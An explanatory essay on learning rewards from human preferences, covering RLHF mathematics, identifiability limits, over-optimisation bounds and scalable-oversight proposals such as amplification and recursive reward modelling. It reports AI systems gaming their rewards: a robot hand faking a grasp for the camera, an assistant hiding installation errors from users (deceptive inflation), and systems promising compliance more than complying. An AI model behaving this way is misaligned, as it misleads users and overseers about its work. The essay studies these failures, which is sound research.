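# Whether human preference data can steer AI systems beyond human experience

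## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on human judgements of their outputs. Developers use it where good behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule, which is true of most of what people want from a chatbot. Raters choose the better of two outputs. A model learns from many such choices to score any output, and developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and leading language models have relied on it since. It depends on people being able to compare outputs, but AI systems increasingly reach situations that no rater has seen or produce work that no rater can assess. Whether human preference data can still steer a system in these cases depends on how the scores are produced.

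Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses what to do in each situation, or *state*. The system tries things, receives a number called a reward, and shifts its policy toward whatever earned more. In a video game, the score provides that number. Scrambling an egg has no score, and a handwritten formula for such a task may capture it only roughly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind instead learned the reward from people's choices. Others had tried this on small problems, but the 2017 work extended it to deep neural networks and set the pattern for later systems.

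The procedure is a loop. The policy acts in a simulated robot body or an Atari game, producing recordings of its behaviour. A contractor who has read a sentence or two about the task watches a pair of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or marks them as incomparable, in which case the pair is discarded. A second neural network, the *reward model*, is trained to fit all the choices so far, which make up the *preference data*. The policy trains on the rewards this network predicts, its behaviour changes, and new clips go to the contractor.

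The method needed little human effort: contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison and saw less than 1% of what the system did. On simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the policy close to the level it reached with the true reward. On seven Atari games, the team used 5,500 comparisons, with more mixed results. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took under an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI staff had also spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. A rater can tell a good flip from a bad one without knowing how to work the robot's joints, so preference data can take a system past what its raters could do themselves, though it is much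 less clear that this extends to behavior they cannot judge.

### From choices to scores

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave those more consistently than they gave absolute scores. Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

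Here r_A and r_B are the rewards that the model assigns to outputs A and B. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater will choose A. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. Because the predictions depend only on the gap between rewards, adding ten to every reward changes none of them, and a reward of 3 is meaningless without other outputs' rewards for comparison.

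Fitting the model means finding rewards that make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison, training computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose the rater picked A. If the model's reward for A was 1 higher than for B, the loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If it was 1 lower, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes A's reward up and B's down nearly three times as strongly. Over thousands of comparisons, the network comes to rely on features that the preferred outputs share. It can then score outputs that nobody compared, which is necessary because people see so few of them.

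Raters sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This lowers the predicted chance of choosing the better clip from 88% to 84% for a gap of 2, and caps it at 95% for any gap. The assumption accounts for errors that fall in either direction. If a rater always errs in the same direction, nobody could distinguish those errors from a sound preference by looking at the choices alone.

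### Training a language model on the scores

For a language model, the state is the user's prompt plus the text the model has written so far. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the procedure to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine answers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they trained the policy on the reward model's scores for its answers to 31,000 prompts, with no human rating those answers. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

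The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% accurate for contractors who had not. So on outputs similar to those in its training data, a reward model predicts a new rater's choices almost as well as a second rater would.

The trouble is that training changes the outputs. A policy that climbs the reward model's score without restraint can end up producing text that scores well and reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting point. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity that training pushes up is, in its main part,

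r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the price of drift. Take an answer that the policy now produces a hundred times as often as the starting model did. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the answer has to score 0.46 higher to pay for the change. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; hence the name KL penalty. A larger β keeps the model near its start, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, and a smaller β gives training more freedom to raise the reward.

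The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, not whether the reward model is right. Most of the answers that people compared for InstructGPT came from models trained only to imitate example answers. A developer who wants behaviour well beyond that of those models has to loosen the penalty, and the policy then produces answers whose scores are based on fewer comparisons.

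A standard reward model has no way to abstain, so it scores an output unlike any in its training data just as it scores a familiar one. It extrapolates the score from whatever features the new output shares with old ones. Extrapolation can work well. InstructGPT answered questions about code, and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data held very few examples of either. But machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs that resemble their training data. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, pointed out that a reward model needs to be accurate on states the system has never visited, to draw the system toward good states and away from bad ones. They knew of no principled solution, but as stopgaps they suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing those to a person,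 or widening the training data until it covered every relevant case.

Training also pushes the AI system toward outputs that the reward model overrates, because those outputs score highly. *Reward hacking* is gaining a high score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the intended task, and later experiments have measured its extent. For Leike and colleagues, the difficulty was telling such loopholes from creative solutions. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, changed the course of a game with a move that no human would have recommended, and a reward that penalized everything unfamiliar would have penalized that move.

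### Human, AI and automatic judgement in 2026

RLHF is now one stage of a longer process. Lambert, who revised his book in September 2026, divides the later training of a language model into imitation of example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last stage, an automatic check supplies the reward, for instance by comparing an answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running tests on code. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly through reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then used preference reward models in a final round to refine the result. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude run many rounds of training and do not publish full details.

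In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model supplies the judgements instead of people, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a well-known version, the judging model uses a written list of principles. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents both as extensions of RLHF, along with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy directly from the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

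These additions lower the cost of feedback more than they solve the underlying problem. An AI judge makes comparisons cheaper, but someone still has to verify that its choices are right. Verifiable rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they cover only what can be checked. No test suite can determine whether advice is wise, so for that kind of work developers still rely on someone's preference or a model of it.

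### States nobody labelled and outcomes nobody can judge

The method can fail in two quite different ways, and the remedy for one does nothing for the other.

An *unseen state* is one unlike anything in the preference data, so its reward is extrapolated. Suppose a cook has learned a family's tastes from a year of their verdicts on his dinners, and one evening he has to feed a guest with a nut allergy. None of those verdicts concerned nuts, although the family would have told him at once not to serve them if he had asked.

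Christiano and colleagues produced the same failure in the Atari game Pong by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of what mattered. Some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they repeated the same sequence of strokes in endless volleys. The game's true score, rather than a human, decided every comparison in this test, so every label was correct. The policies failed because the labels came from early, clumsy play and did not cover what the policy did later. Gathering comparisons throughout training fixed the problem.

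A *hard-to-judge outcome* is one that a rater is shown but cannot evaluate correctly. For example, a homeowner who wants to take out a wall compares two sets of structural calculations and prefers the one with the clearer drawings, even though its beam is too weak. She has both sets in full but cannot tell that the beam is too weak, and a hundred of her neighbours would probably all make the same choice.

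In the 2017 work, OpenAI's researchers wanted a simulated robot to grasp an object, and raters watched it through a camera. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could estimate depth, which improved each judgement without adding more judgements. The Atari game Qbert may be a milder case. When the true score decided the comparisons, the policy performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, but with human raters it never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short Qbert clips confuse people, though they had only one run with human raters.

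Under the Bradley–Terry formula, more data cannot correct an error that most raters share. If 88% of raters prefer the worse of two answers, the fitted reward gap is about 2 in favour of the worse answer. Ten times as many raters of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, and the policy would then be trained to favour the worse answer. The "incomparable" button doesn't prevent this, because it works only when raters know that they can't judge the answers.

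Visual aids such as white lines will not always be enough to help people judge an outcome. Leike and colleagues listed outcomes that unaided people struggle to evaluate, such as machine code, a folded protein, the internal activations of a neural network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects appear years after a judgment would have been useful. Showing unseen states to raters helps only if it happens in time, and some outcomes are so harmful that a system must learn to avoid them without ever causing them. An outcome can also be both new and impossible for people to judge, which is likely for much of what a very capable system produces.

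Two questions follow. The first is whether people, or AI judges standing in for them, can supply comparisons fast enough and in the right places to keep the reward accurate as a system moves into new states. The second is how to steer a system when labelling cannot keep pace because the outcomes exceed what any available rater can assess. This second question is part of what Paul Christiano has called the steering problem, which is how to make a program with given cognitive abilities as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor give accurate training signals to a stronger system. In iterated amplification, a person answers questions by splitting them into easier subquestions, with help from copies of a model. A new model is trained on those answers, and the process repeats with copies of the new model. In debate,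 two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge picks the winner.

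## What preference data leaves undetermined

Several groups of researchers have proved what a developer could learn about raters' reward from unlimited comparisons if the raters' choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. They have also proved what goes wrong when data are limited or raters misjudge what they see. These proofs hold for any system that meets their assumptions, however capable it is, but real systems meet some of the assumptions and break others.

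### Rewards that fit the same comparisons

Only the gaps between rewards matter, and comparisons can determine the gap between two outputs only if they link those outputs, directly or through a chain of others. Suppose the chess players on two islands only play opponents from their own island. Their results determine the rating gaps within each island but not between the islands, so adding 500 points to every rating on one island would not contradict any result.

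Some of what preference data leaves undetermined has no effect on how a model behaves. InstructGPT's raters compared answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to the reward for every answer to one prompt would fit their choices equally well. The policy never has to choose between prompts, so it would behave the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalized this point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Two reward functions that fit the same data cause trouble only if they lead to different policies, so they catalogued the changes to a reward function that would leave each kind of data the same, and checked whether the best policy would also stay the same.

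Take a task with many steps, where raters compare complete runs from start to finish. One change that their choices cannot detect is potential shaping, which shifts reward between the steps of a run:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the system takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The function Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each step adds the number of the state it enters and subtracts the number of the state it leaves. Over a complete run, the intermediate terms cancel and only the starting state's number remains. If all starting states have the same number, every run's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

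The other undetectable change is more dangerous. A step that no run in the training environment could reach can have any reward, because no comparison bears on it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nothing can guarantee the result if a developer then uses the reward in an environment where very different states are reachable. The scores there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some explanations of the data over others. Rewards learned from demonstrations are even more fragile. An expert's choice of action reveals only the average reward over the states it might lead to, so a reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still give actions any value wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old one's. Comparisons of whole runs avoid this problem because they determine the rewards of individual steps, up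 to shaping.

Raters who sometimes make mistakes can provide information that perfectly consistent raters don't, because their error rate depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose outcome A is worth 3, C is worth 0, and B is worth either 1 or 2. A perfectly consistent rater always picks A over B and B over C in both cases. But a policy may have to choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 1.5 on average, and B is the better choice only if it is worth 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, error-prone raters would choose B over C 73% of the time if B is worth 1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 2, so B's value can be estimated from how often they err.

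Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on raters erring exactly as the formula assumes. Their theorem also needs infinite data, with every pair of possible runs compared many times. InstructGPT's comparisons covered only a tiny share of the texts a language model could read or write. For such a system, the data leave the reward undetermined on many states it can reach, as well as on those it cannot.

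InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages that barely appeared in its data, which suggests that a reward model can work beyond its labels despite the theorem. The theorem allows every reward function that fits the data, including absurd ones, whereas a reward model built on a pretrained language model starts with features learned from a great deal of text. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the internal values that feed a language model's last layer. The comparisons then only have to determine the weights, which also apply to outputs that nobody compared. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) uses the same kind of assumption to bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best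 one. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

The condition for this is feature coverage, which roughly means that the compared outputs have to vary in every feature that matters. The cook who had to feed a guest with a nut allergy lacked this coverage. His family's dinners never varied in nut content, so a thousand more verdicts on the same dishes would still leave the weight on nuts undetermined. A pretrained model might get the weight right anyway because it has processed many texts about allergies, and this is the reply's real strength. But the theorem doesn't establish this, so it remains an empirical hope. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* also cautions that bounds for a linear reward could understate the errors when human preferences are more complex. The reply also helps only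 with unseen states. Where raters misjudge what they see, the comparisons produce the wrong weights, and good features then extend the mistake to every new output.

The formula also assumes that all raters choose according to the same reward, although their preferences differ. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites two recent results. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that a linear reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons can score one answer above another that is better in every respect. Qiu (2025) proved that several natural requirements for combining people's preferences from limited data cannot all be met at once, a result similar to Arrow's theorem for elections. These problems can arise even when the outputs are familiar.

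### Telling preferences from mistakes

So far we have assumed that raters' choices reflect what they want, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, biases included. We observe only the behaviour the two produce together. If a man walks into a lamppost, he may have wanted to hit it, or he may have tried to avoid it and failed. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

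An AI system cannot guarantee a small loss by hedging among the reward functions that fit the evidence. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever policy the system adopts, its loss under at least one of those functions is at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these contrived ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour must generate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than that. One has a reward of zero for everything and a planner that repeats what the person did. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest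 immediate reward. Flipping the signs of that reward and planner gives a person who hates everything they do and always picks the worst option. Each pair takes only a few extra lines of code. The correct explanation has a flipped version too, since someone who wants health and plans sensibly behaves just like someone who wants illness and plans perversely, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

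The correct explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is and explain details such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. The formal part of their argument depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation has the shortest program.

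Comparisons are a form of behaviour, and behaviour alone can't show whether a choice reflects a preference or a mistake. If most homeowners prefer a design with a weak beam, their choices fit a taste for weak beams as well as they fit ignorance of engineering. The Bradley–Terry formula resolves this by assuming that raters err at random, and most often when two outputs are close in value. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone could never establish them, and advise looking for better ones. People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. A model pretrained on human writing has presumably absorbed many of them, and would be unlikely to infer that homeowners like weak beams.

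That is a good answer to the worst case, and it is also relevant to hard-to-judge outcomes, which better coverage does not address. But it works best for mistakes that people already recognise. It also relies on what people say about themselves, and their answers about their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

### How a small average error becomes a large loss

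Now suppose that the raters are right and the reward model is accurate almost everywhere. One kind of answer, which makes up a thousandth of the data, has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 10. Every other answer has a true reward of 5 and a score of 5. The average error on the data is only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. But training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring answers, which are the overrated ones. If the policy comes to give only those answers, the average error rises to 10, a thousand times the error on the data, and the average true reward falls from about 5 to 0.

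The factor of a thousand is the ratio between how often the new policy gives the answer and how often the answer appeared in the data. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a similar general bound for a related training method. If no output becomes more than C times as common as it was in the training data, the error can grow by at most a factor of C. Outputs that exceed this limit, including any that never appeared in the data, need a separate term in the bound, and a low training error doesn't limit the error on them.

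A KL penalty limits how far the trained policy can raise an answer's probability above the starting model's. The policy that best balances score against penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. Suppose the starting model gives an overrated answer a thousandth of the time, and that answer scores 5 points above the others. The new policy gives it 1.2% of the time with β at 2, 13% with β at 1 and 96% with β at 0.5. A modest change in β can therefore turn a harmless error into a serious one, and the scores look excellent in both cases.

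Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty's usefulness depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that big overestimates become rare fast enough, relaxing the penalty keeps improving outcomes. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores but are no more useful than the starting model. For example, if the starting model gives an answer once in a trillion times and the reward model overrates it by a million points, a policy that gives it once in a thousand times gains 1,000 points on average. Yet the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02, because it behaves as before 99.9% of the time. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, so their result is mainly a warning about future sources of reward.

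Zhu and colleagues showed that collecting more preference data of the same kind may not help. They built a problem with only four possible answers and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula. As comparisons accumulate, the fitted reward converges on the true one when errors are weighted by how well the data covers each answer. Yet the policy that picks the highest-scoring answer stays at least 0.1 worse than the best policy on average, for any number of comparisons. An answer with few comparisons can win them by luck and receive too high a reward, which makes the policy more likely to pick it. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore judges a neural reward model by the true reward of the policy it leads to, as well as by its accuracy on the original data. Later experiments have measured this decline in true reward in language models.

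*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for high average reward can produce a policy with the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Suppose a policy's goal matches the intended one except in one situation in a thousand, where it loses 5 points. Its average shortfall is 0.005, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum would accept it. If those situations later become common, the policy will pursue the wrong goal in all of them. Training to minimize the worst-case shortfall excludes such policies, because the loss in a single situation counts in full, however rare that situation is. But this method requires the correct reward in the rare situation, and preference data does not provide it for unseen states.

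Errors in a learned reward can cause more loss on longer tasks. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the loss when a developer uses a learned reward in a new environment. With everything else equal, the bound is ten times as large for a system that looks ten times further ahead. The actual loss may be smaller than the bound, but the guarantee is weaker for systems that plan months ahead than for those that plan over shorter periods.

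### Staying within the data, or adding to it

Zhu and colleagues' own remedy is a pessimistic method that treats the fitted reward as uncertain. It collects all the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well and rates each policy by the least favourable of them. An answer that raters compared often keeps most of its score, while a rarely compared one loses a lot. If the uncertainty is 7 points for the overrated answer and 1 for the others, the pessimistic scores are 3 and 4, and the policy does not change. In the four-answer problem, the shortfall now shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, instead of staying at 0.1.

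The KL penalty is a rough version of the same idea, and Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as justifying its use in InstructGPT. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) objects that the guarantee for the pessimistic method requires rewards to stay within fixed bounds, which a neural network's may not. A deeper limit is that the method guarantees only a policy nearly as good as any that the data cover well. If coverage is ten times poorer, the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues proved that in the worst case no method can do much better. Pessimism therefore protects against unseen states by keeping the system away from them. A system trained this way on human preferences would probably not have played AlphaGo's surprising move.

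To steer a system into states that past data doesn't cover, a developer needs new labels. A random sample of 1,000 answers contains none of the overrated kind about 37% of the time. Once the policy has begun to favour that kind, almost every sample contains it, and a few comparisons are enough to reveal the error. Fresh comparisons corrected the Pong policies in the same way. Zhu and colleagues also find that the most informative comparisons are between answers whose features differ in ways that past data covered poorly. Reweighting the old labels toward what the policy now does, as in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is cheaper, but it can't help where there are no labels. Fresh labels help with unseen states, but only if the system can visit a bad state without serious harm before anyone has labelled it bad. They don't help with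 outcomes that are hard to judge, because they come from the same raters.

A system can also be cautious when it acts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a scheme in which a capable system gives a score U to each possible action, always including a fallback such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Several weaker overseers, which can be small models or simple rules, also score the actions. The penalty Δ for an action is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. The system takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The overseers don't have to agree on what would be good, as long as their scores change when an action departs from the fallback in a way that matters.

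The number λ sets how cautious the system is. If the developer will tolerate violations in 5% of actions, then λ goes up by 0.95 after each violation and down by 0.05 after each safe action, so it stays level only at 19 safe actions per violation. If violations come more often, λ climbs until the system always chooses the fallback. The fallback causes no violations, so the long-run rate cannot stay above 5%. This argument holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, which is rare for a guarantee about unseen states. Overman and Bayati tested the scheme on software repairs, with a deliberately misaligned agent, and on text-based games that record ethical violations. In both, the violation rates came close to the targets.

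The guarantee requires a safe fallback and someone to observe every violation. If a violation goes unnoticed, λ falls and the system becomes less cautious. The scheme also limits only the rate of violations, so it offers little protection where a single violation would be irreversible. It can handle states that nobody labelled and outcomes that nobody could judge in advance, as long as the harm can be observed afterwards.

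### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters often can't see the harm. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who sees only an observation of what a system did, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what the system did and compares options by their average reward under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything. Lang and colleagues proved that, even with infinite comparisons, it then trains the policy to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

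The following two installation tasks are modelled on theirs, with made-up numbers. In the first, an assistant can try to install a driver, and an attempt fails half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with an error message 0, and a failure with the message suppressed −2, because the user doesn't know anything is wrong. Not trying is worth 4. Successes always appear in the log. A user who finds no mention of the driver thinks it 90% likely that the assistant did not try and 10% likely that it hid a failure, and so values the outcome at 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.4.

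The other task is to install a software library, again with a 50% chance of failure. By default, the log shows errors if the installation fails and is empty if it succeeds. Detailed logging would let the user confirm that the installation worked, but it adds so much text that the value of a success falls from 10 to 8. A failure and a skipped installation are both worth 0. The user thinks there is only a 20% chance that an empty log means success, so they estimate its value at 2.

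| Task | What the assistant does | True value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Installs, shows errors | 5 | 5 |
| Driver | Installs, hides errors | 4 | 6.7 |
| Driver | Does not try | 4 | 3.4 |
| Library | Installs, default log | 5 | 1 |
| Library | Installs, detailed log | 4 | 4 |
| Library | Does not try | 0 | 2 |

RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors in the driver task and to write detailed logs in the library task, and both are worse than just installing the software. Lang and colleagues call the hidden errors *deceptive inflation*, because the trained policy looks better than the best policy by making the rater overestimate it more. They call the detailed logs *overjustification*, because the trained policy makes the rater underestimate it less than the best policy does, but performs worse. More trust from the user would not fix the library task, because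 the default log, which is the right choice, never looks best. If the user thought an empty log was more than 40% likely to mean success, skipping the installation would look best instead.

Deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both must occur whenever the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best, provided that a given state always produces the same observation. The proof assumes nothing about the system's intentions. A policy's apparent value is its true value, plus the amount by which the rater overestimates it, minus the amount by which the rater underestimates it. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so it must benefit from more overestimation (deceptive inflation) or less underestimation (overjustification).

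The rater in this model has fixed beliefs and does not learn from being misled. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect reasoner who knew the policy exactly would not be fooled, since she could work out its average value without looking at any log. Real users may get somewhat closer to this after an empty log or two has wasted their time. In other respects the model overestimates people, because it assumes that they weigh their beliefs correctly and err only at random. The software tasks are toy examples, and finding out how far real raters are misled requires experiments on people.

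*The Compliance Gap* (2026), a preprint, considers the extreme case in which the reward depends only on what a system writes and the user cares only about what it does. Its theorem is that systems will promise to follow instructions more often than they follow them. The preprint calls this inevitable, but it assumes that training favours text that sounds helpful. Without that assumption, the setup still implies the weaker claim that two systems earn the same reward if they write the same words, whatever each then does.

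### Modelling what the rater believed

OpenAI's raters approved of the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object, because they believed the grasp was real. A learning algorithm that accounted for this belief could credit actual grasping instead of the appearance of it. Lang and colleagues tested the idea on their installation tasks, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF failed in all four versions of the tasks. The method that accounted for beliefs found the best policy in three, though the researchers considered one of those successes luck.

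It failed in the remaining version because the choices did not contain enough information to determine the reward. A successful driver installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely, the choices reveal only their average reward. An average of 10 could mean that each is worth 10, or that installing with errors visible is worth 0 and installing with errors suppressed is worth 20. A policy trained on the 0 and 20 values would hide errors. Lang and colleagues proved that where no such ambiguity exists, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the reward.

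Nobody can write down a real person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work with beliefs about features instead. For example, a mathematician might want proofs to have two features, correctness and clarity. She cannot check long proofs, and she assumes that the clear ones are correct. If she rates only long proofs, she always perceives correctness and clarity as rising and falling together, so no number of ratings can separate the weight she puts on each. If she also rates short proofs that she can check, and some of them are clear but wrong, a developer can work out both weights. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs vary in enough independent ways to span every combination of features that can occur.

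The developer still has to find out whether a given long proof is correct, and the mathematician can't tell. Lang and Forré suggest using a large pretrained model, whose internal features might translate, by a simple linear map, into the features that people think in. They point to sparse autoencoders, which already turn a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The proposal addresses hard-to-judge outcomes directly, but it depends on what the model represents rather than on what the rater can see. They call it preliminary, and their paper is purely theoretical, so it remains open whether a model's features track correctness in cases that no person can check.

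## Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are two plans for training AI assistants that help people evaluate work they cannot check alone, and then using those assistants to supervise more capable systems. For example, a mathematician who cannot check a long proof could have assistants check each lemma, so that she only has to decide whether the lemmas together establish the theorem.

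Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for tasks too large for one person to do or judge, such as setting economic policy or securing a big computer network. A person starts with a question and an untrained model. She writes a subquestion, a copy of the model answers it, and she reads the reply before writing another subquestion for another copy. After a fixed number of subquestions, she answers the original question. The researchers then train the model to give her answer without using subquestions. The improved model replaces the old copies, and the cycle repeats. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and helps produce the training examples.

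One test of iterated amplification uses a table in which each of 64 numbers points to another. Suppose 5 points to 12, 12 to 40, 40 to 3, and 3 to 27. The task is to find the number four steps from 5. The expert can look up single entries but has to ask the model about anything longer. In the first cycle, the expert asks where two steps from 5 lead. The model is still guessing and replies 51 instead of 40, so the final answer is useless. But the expert can answer two-step questions unaided, with two look-ups, and the model learns from those answers to take two steps at once.

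In the second cycle, the same four-step question comes up. The expert asks for two steps from 5 and gets 40, then asks for two steps from 40 and gets 27. Training teaches the model to answer 27 directly. In the next cycle, the expert can build an eight-step answer from two four-step ones. By the fifth cycle, the questions can be up to 63 steps long, although the expert never splits a question more than one level down.

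The model learned this task and four others, such as finding the shortest route through a network, almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question. The expert stepped in between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. A model can therefore learn from a target built partly from its own answers, without an outside score to correct it. But the "expert" was a hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world problems.

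They give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Learning from the results would take about ten years. A person could instead ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong, and copies of the model could split those questions further, into forecasts of passenger numbers or lists of comparable projects. She would still decide how to weigh money against convenience, and the model would learn her values from how she combined the answers. The splitting does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, the next model can still learn from them.

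### Help with judging

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed a month later, keeps preference data as the training signal. Developers first use ordinary RLHF to train an AI system on a task that people can judge. That system then helps people judge the outputs of a second system on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on. Take a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and a person uses their help to rate the novel. Most educated people could do any of the assistants' jobs, so developers can train the assistants on human judgements.

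In recursive reward modelling, the helpers help evaluate the new system's output, rather than contributing to an answer for it to imitate, as they did in the 2018 amplification experiments. The new system is therefore free to write anything that will be rated highly, and may find a plot that none of the helpers would have thought of. It may also exploit whatever the helpers fail to check. For example, if no assistant looks for plagiarism, a system that copies an obscure novel will score well. Leike and colleagues therefore want the list of aspects to be exhaustive, and suggest that one AI system draw it up while another looks for omissions.

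The two methods overlap. Leike and colleagues count recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification, and Christiano and colleagues expected the amplified system to supply a reward, rather than answers to imitate, in many applications. Debate is a related scheme in which opposing systems, rather than independent copies of one model, answer the subquestions.

Recursive reward modelling assumes that judging an output is easier than producing it. This assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because checking the answer is as hard as working it out. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, because a good explanation is usually easier to check than to find.

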